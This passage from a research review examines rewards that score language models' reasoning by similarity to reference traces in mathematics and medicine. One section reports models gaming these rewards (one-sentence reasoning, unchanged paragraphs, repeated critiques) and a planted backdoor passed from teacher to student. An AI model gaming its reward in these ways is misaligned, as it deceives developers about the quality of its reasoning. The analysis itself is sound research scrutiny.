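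An example that Deng and colleagues present as self-verification illustrates the problem. Asked which of four constellations does not lie along the Milky Way, the model correctly answers Leo. Its double-check then describes Perseus as part of the Perseus Arm of the galaxy, Cygnus as part of the Orion Arm and Scorpius as part of the Sagittarius Arm. A constellation is a pattern of stars as seen from Earth, not a part of a spiral arm, so the apparent check repeats the original claim with false support.

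Accuracy can also rise under rewards that contain no information about correct reasoning. *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of a trace without using reference solutions or correct answers. Under GRPO, this reward improved a model's performance on mathematics tests by a relative 11.9 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for training with the correct answers. A gain of two points under a similarity reward is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned its teacher's reasoning. SPEAR's ablations provide somewhat better evidence, because generic anchors and raw tokens, which also reward resemblance to the teacher, brought little or no gain on MATH.

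All of these results come from the teams that devised the rewards. The closest thing to an independent check is Li and colleagues' test of raw-token similarity, a reward that resembles Deng and colleagues' whole-solution reward. They found no benefit from it. Dong and Fan cite a re-evaluation in which many reported gains in mathematical reasoning disappeared against properly tuned baselines. None of the four teams trained a model larger than 8 billion parameters. A larger model might gain less, since it would solve more of the problems without help, or it might more easily imitate a reference without understanding it.

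Li and colleagues could have measured the validity of the reasoning with little extra work. They were already using two process reward models to train student models for comparison, but they published no scores from those reward models for the traces of students trained with SPEAR's reward.

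## Training experiments in medicine

Programs can check most steps in a calculation but few in a diagnosis, so developers of medical models have an extra reason to compare traces with references. Gulluk and Gevaert did this for questions about medical images, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. Kansal and Jha compared several rewards on written cases and concluded that models learn style from a reward for similarity to a reference trace, and reasoning from a reward for mentioning the relevant medical facts. Both teams judged their models by final answers, as the teams in mathematics did.

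### Questions about medical images

Gulluk and Gevaert trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. They fine-tuned it on their generated rationales and then ran GRPO with different combinations of rewards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six datasets.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning only | Format reward | Format and exact answer | Format, exact answer and DTW |
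|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 51.4 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| PMC-VQA | 54.5 | 55.8 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| VQA-RAD | 57.8 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| SLAKE | 76.1 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 81.7 |
| VQA-Med | 68.1 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| OmniMedVQA | 51.0 | 41.0 | 52.2 | 55.7 |
| Mean | 59.8 | 59.4 | 65.9 | 68.9 |

The DTW reward improved accuracy on all six datasets, and the margins of error that Gulluk and Gevaert report overlap only on VQA-RAD. Every run started from a model already trained on the references, so access to them can't explain the difference by itself. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect than the one in SPEAR, where the outcome-reward run never used the teacher's text.

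The format reward gives some idea of how much accuracy can change for other reasons. It is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are between the required markers, and it contains no medical information. Training with it alone raised accuracy on PathVQA by 12.9 points and lowered it on OmniMedVQA by 10. Perhaps the fine-tuned model had often put its PathVQA answers where the scoring program could not find them. Both changes are more than twice as large as the biggest gain from DTW, 4.6 points.

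Many of the questions need only a yes or a no, which a guess gets right half the time. On PathVQA, the full reward brought accuracy to 71.0 per cent overall but only 13.6 per cent on the other questions, which Gulluk and Gevaert call open. For both figures to hold, at least 66 per cent of the test questions must be yes-or-no questions. Mean accuracy on open questions (a category that includes multiple choice) also rose when DTW was added to the other rewards, from 49.2 to 52.5 per cent.

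A more serious difficulty is that the DTW reward compares final answers as well as reasoning. Each sequence ends with the final answer, so DTW always pairs the policy's answer with the reference's. Unlike the exact-answer reward, the DTW reward therefore gives partial credit for an answer that resembles the right one.

For example, take a reference with nine steps and an answer, and two traces whose steps are all at a distance of 0.5 from the reference steps they are matched with. If one trace ends in a wrong answer close to the reference's, at a distance of 0.2, its DTW reward is exp(−0.47) = 0.63. If the other ends in an unrelated answer, at a distance of 0.8, its reward is exp(−0.53) = 0.59. When every answer in a group fails the exact test, GRPO scales such small differences up to full-sized advantages. Some of the three-point gain may come from this softer grading of answers. Gulluk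 and Gevaert do not report a run that leaves the answer out of the DTW comparison, which would have shown how much.

They also report higher scores on several measures of text similarity. Mean ROUGE-L, for instance, rose from 0.719 to 0.748. Like accuracy, these measures compare only final answers, so they largely repeat the accuracy result and provide no information about the traces.

With the same embeddings and references, Needleman-Wunsch alignment gave a mean accuracy of 67.2 per cent, 1.3 points above the exact-answer reward but 1.7 below DTW. Combining the two alignment methods gave 67.6 per cent and was less accurate than DTW alone on five of the six datasets, possibly because two similarity terms give resemblance too much weight relative to the answer. SPEAR's accuracy also fell at its highest similarity weight.

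### References that do not support their answers

Gulluk and Gevaert's references came from a tree search with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. DeepSeek-R1 accepts only text, according to NVIDIA's model page *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*, so it could detect that a step contradicted an earlier one or a medical fact, but not that a shadow described in a step was missing from the scan.

Gulluk and Gevaert adapted their search from *Mulberry* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), replacing its group of judges with a single judge that can't see the image. *Mulberry* had several vision-language models score every candidate step with the image in view. It averaged the scores and removed any step whose average fell below a threshold, along with everything that followed from it. It used a group because models often miss their own errors but more easily spot another model's.

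One of their printed reference rationales addresses whether a stained tissue sample contains liver. It describes small dark nuclei, a pale area that might be a vessel, and signs of inflammation. It then correctly states that liver cells and the liver's typical lobular structure would suggest liver tissue, but it never identifies either in the sample. The last step before the answer is that inflammation "within a structural framework resembling liver tissue" is a strong indicator. Inflammation can occur in any organ, and saying that the tissue resembles liver assumes what the rationale is supposed to show. The final answer is yes, which matches the dataset.

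This rationale is invalid but plausible, because it uses the right vocabulary, names the features a pathologist would look for, and reaches the right answer.

Another reference rationale addresses whether a scan of the upper abdomen shows a kidney. Seven sentences describe the image, two restate the task, and one explains that kidneys usually lie at the back of the abdomen, slightly below the liver and stomach. The answer "No" follows immediately. The list of visible organs does not include the kidneys, which hints at the answer, but no step states that they are absent. The general fact about where kidneys lie would fit the answer "Yes" just as well.

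Some references do support their answers. For a similar scan and a question about the heart, the rationale is that the scan covers the abdomen and the heart is in the chest, so one would not expect to see it. But in three of the nine printed references (the liver, the kidney, and one about bright spots on the wall of the aorta), no step gives an adequate reason for the conclusion. Nine examples are too few to estimate how common this is among the training references, and Gulluk and Gevaert do not report a review by doctors.

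The gain in accuracy may come from learning to describe the image carefully before answering. Most of the kidney reference describes the image, so a policy earns most of its similarity reward on that example by describing the image as the teacher did. This may well help a small model, even if it learns nothing about how to get from the description to a diagnosis. Comparing references with and without their inferential steps could test this explanation.

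### Three rewards from one knowledge graph

Kansal and Jha used only text. Their questions came from a method developed in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025). A program takes a random walk through the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms and relations, and records the path. One path runs from ethinylestradiol, a hormone in contraceptive pills, to cerebrovascular accident (a stroke) and on to gliosis, a kind of scarring in the brain. Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the path into a patient's case with four possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro is then given the path and writes a reasoning trace. Two language models check the question and the trace, and both must approve.

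Kansal and Jha used 24,660 of these questions for training and tested three additions to the usual answer reward.

- **Trace similarity** is the Jaccard overlap between the words of the policy's trace and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.
- **Thinking quality** depends on layout. Half of the score is for writing more than 20 characters, 30 per cent is for words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20 per cent is for numbered lists.
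- **Path coverage** is the word-matching reward described earlier, for naming the entities on the path.

They call trace similarity inferior because such rewards "over-optimize aesthetic mimicry rather than true logical composition". Two sets of experiments with Qwen3-8B in their appendix bear on this claim. In the first, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, which answered 64.98 per cent of the test questions correctly. The columns show how many training questions they used.

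| Reward | 5,000 | 10,000 | 24,660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 69.36 | 67.56 | 70.18 |
| Answer and trace similarity | 68.03 | 65.74 | 65.77 |
| Answer and path coverage | 67.51 | 64.24 | 68.41 |
| All rewards | – | 68.44 | 68.44 |

Adding either trace similarity or path coverage to the answer reward lowered accuracy at all three dataset sizes. Trace similarity did better than path coverage with 5,000 and 10,000 questions and worse with 24,660. Averaged over the three sizes, accuracy was 66.5 per cent with trace similarity and 66.7 per cent with path coverage. Trace similarity may have failed here because it taught mimicry, but path coverage failed by about as much.

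In the second set, Kansal and Jha fine-tuned the model on 19,660 questions with Gemini's traces and used the other 5,000 for reinforcement learning. They also tried rewarding right answers with 0.1 and wrong answers with −1, instead of 1 and 0.

| Reward after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86 |
| Path coverage only | 79.29 |
| Answer only (1 or 0) | 79.46 |
| Answer only (0.1 or −1) | 79.54 |
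| Path coverage and answer (1 or 0) | 68.03 |
| Path coverage and answer (0.1 or −1) | 82.20 |
| All rewards | 55.21 |

The best result, 82.20 per cent, came from path coverage with the second answer reward. No run in this set combines trace similarity with an answer reward alone. Trace similarity appears in only one run, together with thinking quality, path coverage and the ordinary answer reward. Accuracy collapsed in that run, but any of the four rewards could be responsible. The combination of path coverage and the ordinary answer reward had already done badly without the other two.

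The tables therefore do not establish that trace similarity is worse than path coverage, let alone that mimicry is the reason. Showing mimicry would require evidence that traces became more like Gemini's while the reasoning failed to improve, but Kansal and Jha publish neither similarity scores from training nor sample traces from those runs. Their explanation may still be correct, and it fits the SPEAR experiment in which matching raw tokens brought no gain on MATH.

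### How much the path reward added

With only two rollouts per question, replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with 0.1 and −1 hardly ever changes GRPO's advantages, as shown earlier. The two answer-only runs in the second table were almost equal, as expected. The two runs that added path coverage should also have been close, but they differ by 14 points.

Kansal and Jha attribute this to the benefits of penalizing wrong answers. The arithmetic makes that explanation unlikely unless the runs also differed in some way that the paper does not describe. Training may be so unstable that two nearly identical set-ups can end 14 points apart. A copying error is also possible, because 68.03 appears in the first table for a different run. In either case, a lead of 2.7 points over the answer reward alone is weak evidence for path coverage. The test's 3,675 questions are enough to rule out luck in the choice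 of questions, but the lead could still come from chance variation in training.

Path coverage alone, the ordinary answer reward and the harsher answer reward also produced oddly similar accuracies, within 0.25 points of one another. Each raised accuracy by between 8 and 9 points over fine-tuning, even though the first rewards words from the path and the other two reward correct answers. A shared cause might account for much of this gain. For example, reinforcement learning updated all of the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning had trained only a small set of added ones. When Kansal and Jha restricted reinforcement learning to the added parameters too, accuracy fell to 66.75 per cent, lower than before reinforcement learning began. A control run with random rewards would help to separate the effect of the training procedure from that of the reward.

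The team's main results come from a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy was 75.95 per cent with fine-tuning alone and 83.62 per cent with fine-tuning followed by the combined reward. The gain was 7.5 points on questions with four links and 11.1 points on those with five, although no training question had more than three. Kansal and Jha credit the path reward for the model's ability to build longer chains. However, they did not train the larger model with an answer reward alone, and that reward produced most of the improvement in the smaller model.

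### What path coverage measures

Path coverage also counts words, and its formula leaves out the relations between entities, although Kansal and Jha contrast it with "stylistic mimicry" and mention verifying facts against the path in the outline of their algorithm. It compares the model's trace with a short list of names, while trace similarity compares it with every word of a longer reference trace. The names and the words of the reference trace overlap because Gemini could see the path when it wrote that trace.

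For the path about contraceptive pills, the sentence "Ethinylestradiol prevents cerebrovascular accident and gliosis" gets the maximum reward of 1.5 because it contains every word on the list, although the database records the hormone as a risk factor for stroke. The ​true sentence "The pill can raise the risk of a stroke, which leaves scar tissue in the brain" gets 0. An advantage of the list over a full reference trace is that a policy can write the rest of its reasoning in any style without losing reward.

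A path may also be a poor guide to the reasoning a question needs. In one example from Dedhia and colleagues, the path ends at nitric oxide as a treatment for high blood pressure in the lungs, but the correct option is sildenafil. A trace that explains why sildenafil is suitable can still lose credit for not naming nitric oxide.

In another example, the finished 14-billion-parameter model answers a question about a 17-year-old girl with bone cancer whose doctors are considering treatment to restore her weight and muscle. The model correctly chooses the risk that anabolic steroids would harm a pregnancy. But its trace describes her as "not yet of childbearing age", which is false and undermines the reason for the answer. The path reward would not penalize that statement.

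The path for the same question passes through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, another cancer drug, before it reaches pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone. Brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide have little to do with this patient, and the model's trace doesn't mention them. Under the reward formula, mentioning them would have raised the trace's score.

### Tests from the same graph

Kansal and Jha tested their models on ICD-Bench, which Dedhia and colleagues built from the same database with the same method. Training and test questions never share a complete path, but they can share parts of one, so Kansal and Jha checked whether this overlap inflated the results. Accuracy was 82.0 per cent on test questions that shared no facts with any training question, which shows that the model was not simply recalling paths from training. Accuracy was 78.4 per cent on questions that shared a chain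 of three facts, but these made up only 1 per cent of the test, or about 37 questions, so the difference means little.

Besides the shared facts, another problem is that the same language model, Gemini, wrote both the training and test cases, and the same database determined which answers count as correct. A model trained on these cases can learn which connections the database tends to include and how Gemini turns them into questions. This may help explain how a model with 14 billion parameters outscored GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had no training on these questions.

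Examinations from other sources would be a better test. Kansal and Jha report no results on any, but Dedhia and colleagues had earlier tested QwQ-Med-3 on four. They had fine-tuned this 32-billion-parameter model on the same kind of questions, without reinforcement learning. Their models beat other open models by 10 to 20 points on ICD-Bench, but QwQ-Med-3's results on the four outside examinations, without voting over several attempts, were mixed.

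| Examination | QwQ-32B before fine-tuning | QwQ-Med-3 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.62 | 82.72 |
| PubMedQA | 71.00 | 76.00 |
| MedMCQA | 69.26 | 71.03 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 90.46 | 90.64 |

Dedhia and colleagues argue that these examinations mostly test recall rather than reasoning. That could explain small gains, but not a loss of 2.9 points on MedQA, whose questions resemble those of American licensing examinations. The path reward might transfer better than fine-tuning, but no results show this.

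### Later rewards based on knowledge graphs

Jha's group has since revised the reward. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Stephen and Jha (2026) built a graph from a neuroscience textbook and rewarded path coverage only when the answer was correct. This condition prevents a wrong answer from scoring higher than a right one, which the earlier formula allowed. They also capped the path term at 0.8 and penalized very long traces. Reinforcement learning raised mean accuracy from 87.3 to 89.5 per cent on questions with three to five links, but they again did no run with an answer reward alone.

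Stephen and Jha write that their model "is strictly supervised on the validity of its mechanistic reasoning", but the reward still counts words, and their main example does not support the claim. The question in that example describes mice in which researchers have silenced certain nerve cells. According to Stephen and Jha, the trace identifies the cells as local interneurons, links them to the cerebellum, and uses that link to explain the loss of fine movement. The printed trace mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum. It restates the symptoms, asserts that they suggest a problem with adapting motor commands, and rules out the other three options. The answer is correct, but the trace leaves out the chain of causes that the question was meant to test.

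A reward can also check what a trace says about the entities it names. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, built a graph of lung medicine and combined three scores. One grades the diagnosis. Another is the share of medical claims in the trace that the graph supports, with half credit for partial support:

graph score = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

The last is the share of stated relations that have the right type and direction. A trace that claimed a drug treats a disease would lose credit if the graph listed the drug as harmful in that disease. But both shares measure precision without recall, so a trace with only one supported claim and one valid relation gets full marks.

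Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written from the graph and patient records and then applied this reward. The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (per cent correct) | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| Written questions about lung disease (0 to 5) | 4.298 | 4.416 |
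| Diagnosis from patient records (0 to 5) | 4.3575 | 4.3583 |

The model answered one more of the 250 multiple-choice questions correctly, and its answers to written questions improved somewhat. The diagnosis test, which is the closest to medical practice, uses 300 real patient records. The gain there, summed over all the patients, is about a quarter of a point. Fine-tuning had already raised the diagnosis score from the original model's 3.77. Zeng and colleagues did not test the diagnosis reward without the two graph scores, so even the improvement on written questions may not have come from checking the reasoning.

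## Cases in which models gamed the score

Several research teams have reported models that raised their scores against a reference in unintended ways. In the clearest case, a model that answered questions about videos almost stopped reasoning because a single empty sentence scored higher than a real attempt.

### One-sentence reasoning about videos

Tao and colleagues trained a model to predict what an object in a video will do next, for example whether a crouching surfer is about to attempt a manoeuvre. They used GPT-4o to generate the questions and annotations from time-stamped captions. The training set has 11,654 questions about 1,218 videos, which last 28 seconds on average. They trained the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with GRPO without first fine-tuning it on the references.

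With plain DTW as the similarity reward, the policy's reasoning shrank to lines such as "Based on the video content, the correct answer is A", which would fit any question whose answer is A. Such short traces scored well because, as shown earlier, a longer trace has more distances to add up. The rest of the reward did not discourage this, since the policy could still earn the points for the answer and the format without reasoning.

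Tao and colleagues noticed the problem in their plots of response length. After they switched to subsequence DTW, lengths fluctuated at first and then settled. In a run without a similarity reward, lengths stayed unstable.

The table shows accuracy on two general tests of video understanding, MVBench and VideoMME, and on the team's own test, MOSS-Video.

| Training | MVBench | VideoMME | MOSS-Video |
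|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 59.7 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 55.2 | 71.4 |
| Answer and format rewards | 65.2 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
| Answer, format and subsequence DTW | 67.6 | 60.0 | 86.6 |

On MOSS-Video, the answer and format rewards alone produced 17 of the 20 points gained. The similarity reward made more difference on the general tests, where the model got worse after training without it but improved slightly after training with it. Its main benefit may therefore have been protecting general skills during training on one narrow task. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model might have done the same. The comparison includes no run with plain DTW, so it does not show whether the collapse in reasoning reduced accuracy.

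Tao and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the reasoning. Higher scores are better in every row, including the one for repetition.

| Quality | Untrained | Answer and format rewards | With subsequence DTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning agrees with the answer (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Lack of repetition (0 to 10) | 8.87 | 7.80 | 7.23 |
| Logical coherence and knowledge (0 to 10) | 6.97 | 7.80 | 7.59 |
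| Relevance to the video (0 to 10) | 6.82 | 7.45 | 7.35 |

The similarity reward improved the agreement between reasoning and answer but lowered the other three scores. Tao and colleagues nevertheless credit it with better reasoning "across multiple dimensions". The extra repetition is to be expected, because subsequence DTW lets a policy repeat a matching sentence without penalty. The drops in coherence and relevance are small and may be noise. However, GPT-4o also helped to create the references, so any bias towards its own style should have favoured the model trained to resemble those references.

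The improved score is also limited, because it measures only whether the reasoning ends at the option the model then chooses. In about one response in five, the reasoning and the choice still don't match. A response whose reasoning misdescribes the video and reaches a wrong option gets full marks if the model then chooses that option.

### Rewards for word overlap

Researchers ran into similar problems long before reasoning models existed. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a neural network to summarize news articles. Ordinary training on reference summaries does not allow for the many good ways to summarize an article, so they tried ROUGE, the word-overlap measure described earlier, as a reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling words at random and another by always taking the most probable word.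 The update made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE score.

Training a summarization model on ROUGE-L raised its ROUGE-1 score from 38.3 to 41.2 and its ROUGE-L score from 35.5 to 39.1 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports that human readers rated the model's summaries consistently low for readability and relevance. The paper suggests that the model may have lost some of what ordinary training had taught it about language.

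Paulus and colleagues fixed this by combining the two kinds of training:

loss = γ × (ROUGE reward loss) + (1 − γ) × (word prediction loss)

The combination brought ROUGE-1 to 39.9, which gave up nearly half of the gain, but human readers rated its summaries more highly.

A much stronger model also failed with a ROUGE reward. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to revise paragraphs of scientific papers in response to reviewers' comments. The reward was the ROUGE-1 F1 score between the model's revision and the revision the paper's authors made.

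After training, the model often returned the paragraph unchanged. Its revisions were about half as long as before training, and their average length was within 5 per cent of that of the original paragraphs. In comparisons with GPT-4o's revisions, the model's win rate fell from 43.8 to 31.1 per cent when GPT-4o was the judge, and from 48.6 to 42.8 per cent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was.

A model can score higher by leaving a paragraph unchanged than by revising it. Suppose the authors replaced 10 words in a paragraph of 100. The original paragraph then has an F1 score of about 0.90 against their revision. If the model replaces 10 other words, its score falls to about 0.80, however good the changes are. If it changes the right words but chooses different replacements, it scores 0.90, the same as the unrevised paragraph.

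Xu and colleagues also tried a reward based on the probability the model assigns to the authors' revision after writing its own reasoning, rather than on a comparison of texts. With this reward, the reasoning shrank to fewer than 100 tokens. One cause is that most words in a revision are easy to predict from the words before them, so the reasoning hardly affects the total probability. If the reference is "Lionel Messi", a model that has just read "Lionel" will assign "Messi" a high probability even if its reasoning named another player.

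The revisions did not always get worse. The win rate with GPT-4o as judge rose to 47.9 per cent with a mild penalty on the length of the final paragraph, and fell to 31.1 per cent with a strict penalty. A team that looked only at the higher win rate could have missed that the reasoning had almost disappeared.

Xu and colleagues restored the reasoning by giving more weight to the reference words whose probability varied most with the reasoning before them. Traces then grew from about 1,000 to more than 2,500 tokens, and the win rate reached 51.8 per cent. This reward scores the reasoning but not the model's own revision, so the model tended to add explanations to the end of the revised paragraph, which is why the team needed the length penalty.

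### Why BLEU worked for following instructions

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, had more success with BLEU, an overlap measure that researchers devised for machine translation. BLEU calculates what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares p₁ to p₄ and reduces the score of short outputs. With equal weights,

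BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. An output half as long as the reference keeps 37 per cent of its score.

Before any training, the team tested how often BLEU matched people's choices between two chatbot responses. With five references per question, written by language models, it matched 74.2 per cent of them. An eight-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences matched 76.7 per cent, and always choosing the longer response matched 65.1 per cent. BLEU did worse with poorer references, matching 60.9 per cent of choices with a single reference from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

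The team then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following tests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
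| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU worked nearly as well as training with the reward model on both Qwen models, and slightly better on Llama. The random reward had little effect or made results worse, so GRPO alone does not explain the gains. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU-trained model and the model trained with the reward model, without knowing which had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5 per cent of pairs, and the other in 52.5 per cent. The second judge therefore preferred the other model's response in 47.5 per cent of pairs.

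After training with BLEU, the smaller Qwen model opened 51.6 per cent of its responses with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1 per cent. This is unlikely to have been gaming, because fewer than 1 per cent of the references contain the word and using it could hardly raise the score. Training with the reward model produced "Sure!" even more often. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a slight tendency the models already had.

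They attribute their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. A modern model already writes fluently before training starts, so training with an overlap reward mostly selects among readable texts, whereas the 2017 summarization network could lose its fluency. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues' ROUGE reward failed even though they also used a modern model and GRPO.

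The revision task also differed in that the model could score well by copying a text in the prompt that was almost identical to the reference. Prompts for writing tasks usually contain no such text. BLEU also discourages outputs that are too short, through its brevity penalty, and outputs that are too long, because unmatched words lower the shares of word sequences that match the reference. But the measure may matter less than the task, since Chang and colleagues got comparable results with a mixture of BLEU and ROUGE and with a measure based on embeddings.

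The success also has limited relevance to reasoning traces. Writing that shares many phrases with a good response is often good itself, but one wrong symbol can ruin a proof or calculation that otherwise matches the reference. BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics and reasoning, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the many ways of writing equivalent expressions. When they made their models reason before responding, the results were not strong.

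### Too many critiques, then the same one repeated

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to critique two responses and choose the better one. A model that guesses will be right half the time, and the team found that 20 to 30 per cent of correct choices by leading models came with flawed critiques. They therefore added a reward for similarity to a critique written by a person. To measure similarity, another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracted the main arguments from both critiques and compared them.

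At first, the reward was recall, the share of the person's arguments that also appear in the model's critique. The model learned to write many critiques so that some would match. Its training reward rose while its results on separate tests got worse. The team then replaced recall with F1, which also penalizes arguments that do not match.

Recall had looked like the better measure before training. The team had labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect by hand. In one comparison, with Gemini 2.5 Pro matching all the arguments, recall matched the labels on 46 critiques and F1 on 42. The sample is small, but it illustrates how a measure that is accurate on a model's current writing can fail once training rewards the model for scoring well on it.

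F1 worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat the same critiques. Wang and colleagues noticed that responses had become extremely long and that the similarity reward rose while the share of correct choices fell.

Repetition can raise F1 if the scoring model counts every copy as a match. Suppose the person made two arguments and the model makes two, one of which matches. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. If the model writes the matching argument four more times, five of its six arguments match. Precision rises to 0.83, recall stays at 0.50, and F1 becomes 0.63. The model gets no bonus at an F1 of 0.50 and the full bonus above it, so adding the four copies would raise its bonus from zero to the full amount.

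The team responded by instructing GPT-5 mini to check for repeated arguments before it compares the critiques. They also use gating, giving the similarity reward only when the choice is correct. Gating alone would not prevent repetition, because repeated arguments are still rewarded when the choice is correct.

### Paying wrong answers for naming the right things

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, tested gating directly. Their questions require a chain of eight links between Wikipedia articles, hidden among up to 128,000 tokens of text. Each question comes with a list of the people, places and other entities along the chain. The program calculates what share of them a response names and divides this by the highest share in the group. The reward is

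reward = 0.7 × answer + 0.3 × entity score

The team expected a policy to exploit this by listing names from the documents, so they gave wrong answers a total reward of 0. They then trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B without this rule.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average over five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| Answer reward only | 53.7 |
| Entity score for all answers | 57.1 |
| Entity score for correct answers only | 59.0 |

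Training without gating ended with a higher total reward but fewer correct answers. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ungated reward pushed the policy towards listing names. The higher reward is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because some of the difference is built into the formula. If a policy is right half the time and always has an entity score of 0.8, it averages 0.47 with gating and 0.59 without, for the same responses. The ungated policy also had the lower entity score, whereas learning to list names would be expected to raise it.

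Another explanation is that the ungated reward wasted updates. A group of wrong answers has no effect with gating, but without it the entity score alone determines that group's update, at full strength. This could slow progress on the answers even if the model wasn't gaming the score. The ungated reward still did better than the answer reward alone.

Gating did not remove every problem. The gated policy's responses grew longer until, around update 120, many reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer. Those responses earned no reward, and response length fell for a while before rising again.

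### Copying a teacher's flaws

A student model can also fail by matching its teacher too closely. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) define teacher hacking as training in which the student keeps getting closer to the teacher but further from the truth. Researchers usually can't measure distance from the truth, so the team used a third model, the oracle, to represent the truth in their experiment.

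The oracle had three billion parameters, and the teachers and students had between 77 million and 800 million. The team first fine-tuned the teacher and student on the oracle's responses to tasks such as summarizing news and translating from English to German. They then trained the student to match the teacher's probability for every next token, with up to 50 passes through a fixed set of the teacher's responses. On new prompts, the student moved closer to the teacher throughout training, but it moved closer to the oracle only at first and later moved away.

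Here the student generalizes well to new prompts, but part of what it generalizes is the teacher's error. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, the student would stop improving on new prompts even by the teacher's standard.

Several changes reduced the problem.

- It disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote fresh responses during training.
- The distance from the oracle stayed stable when training lasted only one to three passes.
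- With the number of responses fixed, more varied prompts helped. Using a fifth of the prompts with five responses each made the problem worse.
- With the prompts fixed, two or three responses to each were better than one.

Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no oracle. They plotted the student's distance from the teacher against training time on logarithmic scales. The plot was a straight line with fresh responses, but with fixed responses it departed from that line at about the point where hacking began.

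These experiments used neither reinforcement learning nor a similarity formula, so the remedies may not carry over completely. A policy in GRPO writes new responses, but the program usually compares them with the same stored reference on every pass. Deng and colleagues, for instance, made up to 30 passes through their data. The closest equivalents of these remedies would be collecting several references per question and stopping training early.

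The flaws a student copies may also be hard to find. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made a teacher behave harmfully when a prompt contained a certain trigger. The student learned the same behaviour from prompts with the trigger but became better at refusing harmful requests without it, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. The researchers planted both the flaw and the prompts, so the experiment does not show that such behaviour arises by accident.

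### How common gaming is

No one can calculate a rate of gaming from these cases, because no one knows how many similar training runs went well or went wrong unnoticed. Teams also have reason to publish some failures and not others. Tao, Xu, Wang and their colleagues all describe gaming of a simpler reward to help argue for their own. Teams that abandoned a reward after a failed run may have published nothing.

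Some developers add protections before they have seen a problem. Kansal and Jha, for example, reduced their trace-similarity reward for repetitive text, although Jaccard overlap already gives no credit for repeated words. Readers would need the traces to tell whether some failures, such as the collapse of Kansal and Jha's run that included the "thinking quality" reward, were cases of gaming.

To estimate how often models game these rewards, researchers would have to choose a set of rewards and models in advance, train with all of them, and inspect the reasoning in every run. So far, teams have mostly noticed gaming when it left an obvious sign, such as a one-sentence trace, an unchanged paragraph or the same critique repeated many times. A policy that copied a reference's phrases around a false step would leave no such sign, because its traces would have a normal length and a high similarity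 score, and its answers could still be right.

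## Whether a high similarity score goes with correct reasoning

Before a model is trained on the similarity score, reasoning traces that are closer to a reference tend to have correct answers and better expert ratings, but the correlation is moderate at best. Scores that compare wording often miss a false step worded like the reference and penalize a correct step worded differently. Two teams have tried to strengthen the correlation by comparing the kind of reasoning in each step or the number it produces, instead of the wording.

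### TACReward

*Reasoning-Aware Proxy Reward Model using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes TACReward, a reward that does not depend on wording. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labels each step of a reasoning trace with one of 20 activities, such as "Formulate Strategy", "Simplify Expression" or "Check Validity", and does the same for a solution by the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. A program then compares the two lists of activities using techniques from process mining, the analysis of records of how people and computers carry out procedures.

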